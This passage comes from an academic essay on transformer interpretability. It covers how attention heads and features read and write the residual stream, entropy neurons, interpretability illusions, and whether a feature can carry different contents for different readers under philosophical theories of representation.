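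The score for whole heads did not reliably distinguish pairs known to communicate from random pairs. Merullo and colleagues then used singular value decomposition to split a head's combined value and output matrices into 64 parts, each with one direction it reads and one it writes. Scoring the parts separately made the connections much clearer. One part of an inhibition head (head 6 in layer 8) had a score with a mover head that was five standard deviations above the average for the inhibition head's parts.

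Removing the highest-scoring part from a single inhibition head generally reduced the mover's preference for attending to the correct name by 7–14%, although one of the four heads made little difference. When the researchers set a head's output to different points along its channel, one end shifted the mover's attention away from the first name and the other end shifted it away from the second, regardless of which name was correct. The channel therefore carried a position in the text rather than a particular name.

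The same channels help explain why the model is bad at finding the item missing from a repeated list. Three of them together form a space with a region for each position in the list, but the regions begin to break up at around nine or ten items. Setting the activity to the correct region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for lists of three items. For eight items, accuracy reached about 51% with this change, roughly what the unaltered model achieves with four.

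Merullo and colleagues started from heads whose jobs were already known, and they found no such low-dimensional channel into a head's keys. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, instead calculated C for every possible writer and reader in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For a stream with d dimensions, randomly oriented weights give an average C² of 1/d. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs differed from this by more than two standard deviations, but not all in the same direction:

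| How the later head reads in GPT-2 small | Pairs above chance | Pairs below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 55% | 34% |
| Queries | 61% | 27% |
| Values | 25% | 65% |

When a pair's coupling is below chance, the reader picks up less of the writer's output than it would with random weights. This makes it closer to the blind reader, not the opposed one. Wang tracked Pythia models during training and found that strong coupling appeared within the first thousand steps, while below-chance coupling appeared only later, so the models seem to learn what to ignore as well as what to read.

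The map shows which channels the weights allow, not which ones the model uses on a given text. To test the map, Wang fixed the outputs of a group of 30 strongly connected heads in GPT-2 small at their average values. This removed 94.7% of the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of the same size spread over the same layers.

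Wang also used the map to choose two dimensions of the stream, and deleting them destroyed 82–96% of this copying ability in six models. But the two dimensions are probably necessary for much besides copying, because deleting them also raised average loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats. Even the least affected model gave the actual next token, on average, only about a quarter of its former probability.

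To find out what heads read on particular prompts, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, applied singular value decomposition to the product of each head's query and key matrices. This writes the head's score, before scaling, as a sum over pairs of directions:

qᵢ · kⱼ = Σₘ σₘ (uₘ · xᵢ)(wₘ · xⱼ)

Each pair has a strength σₘ, a direction uₘ that the head reads at the attending token, and a direction wₘ that it reads at the other token. Franco and colleagues split the stream into the parts each earlier component had written along each direction. They then removed these parts, starting with the most influential, until the head's attention fell below a threshold. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, most of the signals they identified used a single direction.

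The signals that a head uses can change with the prompt. In GPT-2 small, the mover head that Merullo and colleagues studied received markedly different signals depending on whether the correct name came first or second. When it came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the mover attended to that mark. When it came first, the mover relied on more general cues about parallel phrases. A language model generated these descriptions of the signals. Its descriptions distinguished the relevant contexts from random ones better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

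Tests on larger models suggest that heads also favour some words as sources. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with up to 32 billion parameters and measured how much information a word carries by how far it shifts a model's answers to 150 questions. The directions that heads read through their value matrices tended to point towards the more informative words, so a specific name such as "Newton" has more influence on other tokens than a pronoun such as "he" does.

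### Features and the heads that read them

Ameisen and colleagues trace connections between learned features instead of whole heads. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network whose features each read the stream at one layer and contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model with these features, the most likely next token stayed the same for about half of the test prompts. To analyse a prompt, they add corrections for the remaining errors and fix the attention and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. This makes the direct effects between features linear, and the researchers can draw them as an attribution graph. Several groups have since built versions for open models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list two public libraries, one of which covers models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen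 families.

Holding attention fixed doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. To explain this, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, divide each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens. They tested the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that copied the name were reading, among other things, a feature at "Sally" for the name of an aunt or uncle.

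Kamath and colleagues removed this feature only from the input to those heads' keys. The heads' value matrices and all the other readers still received it, but the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The feature therefore helped determine where the heads attended, apart from anything it contributed to what they copied. A comparable experiment in a brain would have to change the signal that one target receives from a neuron without changing the signal to the neuron's other targets.

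Haiku also has heads that read the same features with opposite signs. It answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether a banana is red. One set of heads scores "banana" higher when the later colour word is "yellow" and lower when it is "red". Another set does the reverse. The first set's output leads to features for plausible properties, and the second set's output leads to features for false statements. When the researchers replaced some of the "yellow" signal with "red" in these heads' queries, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

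These heads resemble the aligned and opposed readers, except that the sign belongs to a pair of features rather than a single direction. A "yellow" feature raises the first set's score for "banana" but might lower the score for something that is never yellow.

Another way to find a feature's readers is to measure how much of each head's input comes from a chosen part of the stream. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) does this for a task about what characters in a story believe. The queries of later heads read one set of directions, which helps the heads find the answer, and their values read a different set, which contains the answer.

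Language models can represent some quantities, such as the number of characters in a line, as positions on a curve through several dimensions rather than along a single direction. A head can then rotate the curve to compare the character count with another quantity. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested whether the same holds for quantities such as bracket depth and indentation in three open models. They found similar curves when the model could work out the quantity from the token itself, but not when it had to combine information from several places. The models also differed in how strongly their heads transformed the curves.

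### Writing where the final map barely reads

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the unembedding in GPT-2 small gives almost no weight to about a dozen directions of the stream. It could read every direction, because it has 50,257 outputs and only 768 inputs. Muscles could not read every direction of motor cortex activity, because motor cortex has far more neurons than there are muscles.

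Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, write almost entirely in these directions. Their output weights are large, which is surprising because training penalises large weights and no later layer can read what they write. They work through normalisation, as in the example of the blind reader. Suppose two candidate tokens have scores of 4 and 2 and the rest are negligible, so their probabilities are 88% and 12%. If an entropy neuron doubles the length of the stream, normalisation halves both scores and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The same token is still the most likely, but the prediction is less confident.

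Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing each neuron's activity at its average, first letting the normalisation factor change and then holding the factor constant. Holding it constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made the effect on the model's loss much smaller for six entropy neurons. Anyone who only multiplied an entropy neuron's output weights by the unembedding would conclude that the neuron did almost nothing. They found similar neurons in several model families, including LLaMA 2 7B.

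Later experiments in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) support this account of the mechanism. In versions of GPT-2 trained to work without normalisation, the entropy neurons had no effect and the models were overconfident. Further training, such as training a model to follow instructions, also changes its confidence, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after it, so these neurons don't seem to explain that change.

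Entropy neurons may also affect which answer a model gives. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), fixing their activity at its average switched models between answering from the prompt and answering from stored knowledge more often than fixing the activity of random sets of neurons did. Dividing all the scores by the same number can't change their order, so in these cases the entropy neurons must have done more than rescale the scores.

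## Whether a transformer feature has a different content for each reader

A transformer's weights show which directions each head and feed-forward neuron reads, but not whether those components are consumers. On theories that base content on use, a consumer needs a job at which it can succeed or fail, as the eye circuit and the food circuit do. Training adjusts all of a language model's weights together to lower the loss, a single measure of how badly the model predicts text, and nobody assigns a separate job to each attention head. If predicting text is the only job in the network, a feature's only consumer is the whole model, and its content can't vary from reader to reader.

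### One loss and many readers

A single loss can still give readers separate functions. Suppose two readers of the pair r = (n₁, n₂) have weights a and b, so their outputs are p = a · r and q = b · r. The first output should match X and the second Y, and the loss is the sum of their squared errors:

L = (p − X)² + (q − Y)²

Training changes each weight according to how much a small increase in it would change L. These rates of change are 2(p − X)r for a and 2(q − Y)r for b, so the change to each reader's weight depends on that reader's error and not on the other's. For example, if p is 3 when X is 1, and q equals Y, training changes a but not b.

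Now suppose that the loss depends only on the total of the two outputs:

L = (p + q − X − Y)²

If X = 1 and Y = −1, outputs of 2 and −2 give a loss of zero, although each is off by 1. Training always makes the same adjustment to both readers, so it gives neither a separate task.

A transformer lies between these cases. Its heads add their outputs to one stream, so one head can make up for another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite evidence that normally inactive components can take over when experimenters disable others. But the training loss is also a sum over a huge number of predictions, so a head that matters mainly when a text repeats a name is adjusted mainly in response to such texts.

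Training on a single loss doesn't rule out separate functions for attention heads. Natural selection also has one overall measure, reproduction, yet the heart and the lungs have different functions because they contribute to it in different ways. Researchers still have to find out what a head contributes before they can say what counts as its success.

### Heads as consumers

Heads fit Millikan's theory, which bases functions on past successes, fairly well. A head has its present weights because changes towards them lowered the loss on earlier texts. Training also adapts the writer to its readers, as Millikan requires of producers and consumers. With the first loss above, the adjustment to whatever produces the pair depends on 2(p − X)a + 2(q − Y)b, which combines both readers' errors. On this theory, the feature's content for each reader is the fact about the text that had to hold for that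 reader's response to lower the loss.

Cao's conditions exclude heads because a head gains no rewards by acting on its environment and, once training ends, applies the same fixed rule to every input. A whole model that learns by acting and receiving rewards comes closer to meeting the conditions. If only the whole model qualifies as a consumer, its features have just one consumer.

Cappelen and Dever (2021) introduce the problem in *Making AI Intelligible* with a story in which a bank holds a similar view. A neural network gives a customer, Lucie, a credit score of 550, and the bank refuses her a mortgage. She points to a neuron in the middle of the network and asks what its output of 13,483 means. The bank replies that the output means nothing by itself and that only the whole network assesses her. Lucie doubts that meaningless steps could add up to a meaningful score.

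Cappelen and Dever explore a theory based on function without endorsing it. They suggest that an AI system's purpose could come from its designers' intentions, from whatever counts as the system's own survival, or from the goals of people and system together. Each of these would give a purpose to the whole system. The designers of GPT-2 had no intentions for head 6 in layer 8, so if that head has a function, the function must come from training.

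Cappelen and Dever give another example that shows how training could change a content. A network learns to detect loans that customers won't repay, and the bank then changes its feedback from "right" or "wrong" to the amount of money each decision lost. A $1,000 loan with a 40% chance of default has an expected loss of $400, while a $100,000 loan with a 2% chance has one of $2,000. The original network should flag the small loan, and the retrained one should flag the large loan. Cappelen and Dever argue that the retrained network's verdicts concern costly default, so it isn't making more mistakes even if it predicts default less accurately. By the same reasoning, if later training changed what one head needed from a feature but not what another needed, the feature would gain a new content for the first head only.

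Shea's theory depends on tasks instead of consumers, and it counts learning among the processes that can give a system functions. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that a language model therefore doesn't need an evolutionary history to have representations. They overstate Shea's emphasis on downstream consumers, since the theory doesn't require a separate consumer, but they are right that researchers need to trace what a model does with its internal states. Correlations are a poor guide to what those states represent, and Landau and Keren cite a proof that the number of accidental correlations grows with the size of the model.

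If a language model has only one task, predicting the next token, Shea's theory gives little reason to divide a feature's content between heads. But if choosing the right name and continuing a list are separate tasks, a feature that helps with both may have a separate content for each task. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* stipulates the task, as a set of inputs with a measure of output quality, so it doesn't have to be discovered. Discovering it would be difficult, because developers train a model in several stages with different objectives, and it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt also creates functions.

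Harding divides a network at one layer into an upstream part that produces the activity and a downstream part that uses it. For Harding, the activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the activity could misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions close to the first two but doesn't require the possibility of error. Both accounts treat everything above the chosen layer as a single consumer. But a researcher could instead treat one head as the downstream part and stipulate a task for it. The same criteria would then test what the activity represents for that head.

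A head can therefore be a consumer if the theory requires consumers only to have a function, but not if it requires them to benefit from their own successes.

### What activates a feature and what it does

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and asking a language model what those texts have in common. This gives an input-based description, whereas an output-based description states how the feature affects the model's predictions. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses two methods to produce output-based descriptions. One multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The other amplifies the feature and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

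One feature in their study responds mainly to text about business competition but promotes words related to war. The two descriptions are compatible because the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the descriptions by amplifying three features in turn and asking a language model which set of generated texts matched a given description. For features of the residual stream in Gemma-2 2B, the model chose correctly 49% of the time with input-based descriptions and 56.5% with descriptions from the unembedding, compared with 33% for guessing. Input-based descriptions better predicted which sentences would activate a feature.

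They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features:

| Relation between the descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| The output-based description is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

These shares apply only to features whose two descriptions both passed the researchers' tests, so they may not hold for features in general. Input-based descriptions also depend on which texts the researchers have. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled features with no known activating text and wrote prompts based on the features' effects on the output. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled features in the residual stream and 9% of those in the feed-forward layers.

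A difference between a feature's causes and its effects does not establish a difference between its readers. The similar dispute over the frog's signal arises even with one consumer. The unembedding method describes how one reader would respond if nothing intervened between the feature and the output. The amplification method adds together the responses of all the readers.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature for which these two methods would give different results. The feature is in layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model and responds to the word "primary". Applying the unembedding to its direction gives high scores to "primary" and its variants, which suggests that the feature makes the model say "primary". But when Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model mostly repeated "school", as if it had just read "primary". The layers between the feature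 and the unembedding apparently use it as a sign that the current word is "primary" and predict what usually follows. The unembedding's reading is decodable, but there is little reason to think that it helped the model during training, since texts rarely repeat "primary" immediately.

A feature in layer 22 behaved differently. The unembedding associates it with tokens such as "hair", which were not among the words that activated it most, but moderately amplifying the feature made the model write fluently about hair. To measure this difference, Arad and colleagues gave each feature two scores. The input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens the unembedding ranks highest for it. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes those 20 tokens. They sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. Input scores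 were high mainly in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third, and few features scored high on both.

The output score helps to choose features for steering, which means changing a model's activity to push its text towards a concept. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over an earlier benchmark, but when they repeated the benchmark themselves, they got higher scores even before removing any features. From those higher scores, removing features with low output scores raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the features that correlate best with a behaviour are often not the best for producing it.

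### Interventions that work through unused directions

Amplifying a feature can also mislead, because the change can affect the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that copies its input. An input x produces three internal numbers, (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number equals x but doesn't affect the output. Changing the second would strongly affect the output, but it is always 0. So x reaches the output only through the third.

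Suppose that x is 1, and an experimenter copies in activity from a run in which x was 5:

| What the experimenter copies | Internal numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Everything | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The position along the direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction (1, 1, 0) seems to carry x to the output only because the last two changes have the same effect. It combines a number that varies with x but is not read and a number that is always 0 but would affect the output if it varied. Copying the position along this direction moves the second number away from 0, which no input to the network could do.

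Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, in the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John. The feed-forward layer of layer 8 lies between the inhibition heads and the mover heads, and earlier research had found that it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues searched its activity for the direction that best altered the model's answer. They then copied activity from sentences with the names in the opposite order and measured how much the model's preference for the correct name fell:

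| Activity copied from the layer | Fall in preference |
|---|---|
| All of it | −8% |
| Position along the learned direction | 46.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that the layer's output weights read | 13.5% |
| Only the part that they don't read | 0% |

Copying all of the layer's activity slightly strengthened the preference for the correct answer, while copying only one direction almost halved it. The layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activity are output-null, meaning that changes along them don't affect the layer's output. The unread part of such a direction can lie in these dimensions.

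Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the observed cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

The most recent results support part of that reply. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if we split a state into parts at right angles, the effects of copying the parts add up approximately to the effect of copying the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In the tiny network, where the sum is exact, the direction with the largest effect is about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). Copying the position along it raises the output by 8.3 and copying everything else lowers it by 4.3, for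 an actual change of 4. A training method that rewards larger effects will favour such directions even though they don't isolate x any better.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested a common method of this kind at 18,221 locations in six small language models. At about 90% of these locations, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state. When they trained directions to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. Even the stream direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as a success would fail a strict version of this comparison. Copying it reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7%, while copying the whole stream reduced it by 123.6%.

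These results matter for any theory on which past use fixes content. If pushing activity along a direction changes the output, then some reader can respond to that direction. But if ordinary text never produces that activity, the response played no part in the model's past successes, so on such a theory it gives the direction no content.

### Changing a feature for one reader

When experimenters amplify a feature in the stream, they change it for every later reader. Tanyel and Ayvaz partly separated the routes by fixing every head's attention while they changed the stream, so the change could affect what later heads copied but not where they attended. For example, in a review containing the words "I cherished it", copying the whole state at the verb, halfway through the model, had 9% of the effect of replacing the entire review, while copying a learned direction had 86%. Fixing attention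 removed nearly all of the difference. Across all locations, it removed 58% of the learned directions' excess effect but only 10% of the effect of copying whole states. Much of the excess therefore came from heads attending to places they wouldn't have attended to after an ordinary change of input.

Kamath and colleagues' Aunt Sally experiment was more selective, since they removed a feature only from the input to a few heads' keys. The result shows that those heads used the feature, but not that it meant something else to another reader, because two readers can use the same information in different ways. In the three-number stream, for example, the mark for a name increases one head's attention and reduces another's. If both responses help because the word is a name, "this is a name" is the mark's content for both heads.

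To show that a feature has different contents, an experimenter needs texts in which it would be right for one reader and wrong for another. Suppose that two heads in the same layer read the feature for business competition and war. Head A uses it to find the competing companies, and head B uses it to make "war" more likely as the next word. The experimenter could switch the feature on in one head's input at a time and measure whether the model's predictions improve. If the heads depend on different facts, the results should be:

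| Text | Feature on for head A only | Feature on for head B only |
|---|---|---|
| Business competition, followed by "war" | Better | Better |
| Business competition, followed by another word | Better | Worse |
| Military history, followed by "war" | No better | Better |

If both heads depended on the text being about business competition, the two columns would match. Choosing heads in the same layer prevents a change to one from affecting the other. The experimenter should also hold the normalisation factor fixed and keep the feature within its ordinary range, since otherwise the heads might respond in ways that training did not shape.

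A theory based on learned use also requires evidence from training. Researchers with the training texts and saved versions of the model could find out which texts shaped each head's response to the feature. If texts about competition shaped head A, and texts with "war" as the next word shaped head B, the two contents would have separate histories, like those of the eye and food circuits.

### Brains and transformers compared

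Such an experiment would be much harder in an animal:

| | Brain | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Readout weights | Mostly estimated from recordings | Available exactly |
| Readers of a signal | Usually only a small sample known | Possible to list completely |
| Changing the signal for one reader | Rarely possible | Possible by editing that reader's input |
| Connections | Each neuron reaches particular cells | Each layer's output reaches all later layers |
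| Learning history | Mostly lost | Repeatable if researchers keep the data and saved versions |
| What counts as success | Depends on the animal's needs and learning | The loss is explicit, but each head's contribution is not |

Baker and colleagues note that stimulating or silencing neural activity often affects a whole region rather than a specific circuit. In a transformer, an experimenter can change one number in one head's input and leave everything else alone.

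The transformer's wiring also makes it harder to identify a feature's consumers. In a brain, a connection from one area to another is at least some evidence that the second area uses the first one's signals. In GPT-2 small, the output of the first feed-forward layer reaches 132 later heads and 33,792 later feed-forward neurons whether or not they use it, so we can tell which are consumers only from their weights and responses. We still have to decide whether a consumer is a single neuron, a head or a group of heads.

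We can't determine the contents from the exact weights either. Harding points out that we can describe every calculation in a network and still not know how its later layers use information about a property such as a word's part of speech. To identify the content, researchers have to find out which facts about the text make the head's response useful, much as they would for a brain circuit.

### Labelling a feature with one phrase

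A single phrase is enough to describe a feature's content if all its readers depend on the same fact, even if they use it differently. On the current evidence, "the current word is 'primary'" is a good label for the feature in layer 8, because it explains both what activates the feature and why amplifying it produces "school". The unembedding suggests the label "says 'primary'", which would be wrong.

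The feature for business competition and war needs a longer label, such as "responds to business competition and promotes words about war". That label still describes the readers' combined effect. If an experiment like the one above found that two heads depend on different facts, the label would also have to name the heads, because the same activation could be correct for one head and mistaken for the other.

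A partial label is enough for many purposes. Detecting a topic requires knowing what activates the feature, and steering the model requires knowing what amplifying it does. Explaining a particular answer also requires knowing which heads used the feature on that text and what they used it for.
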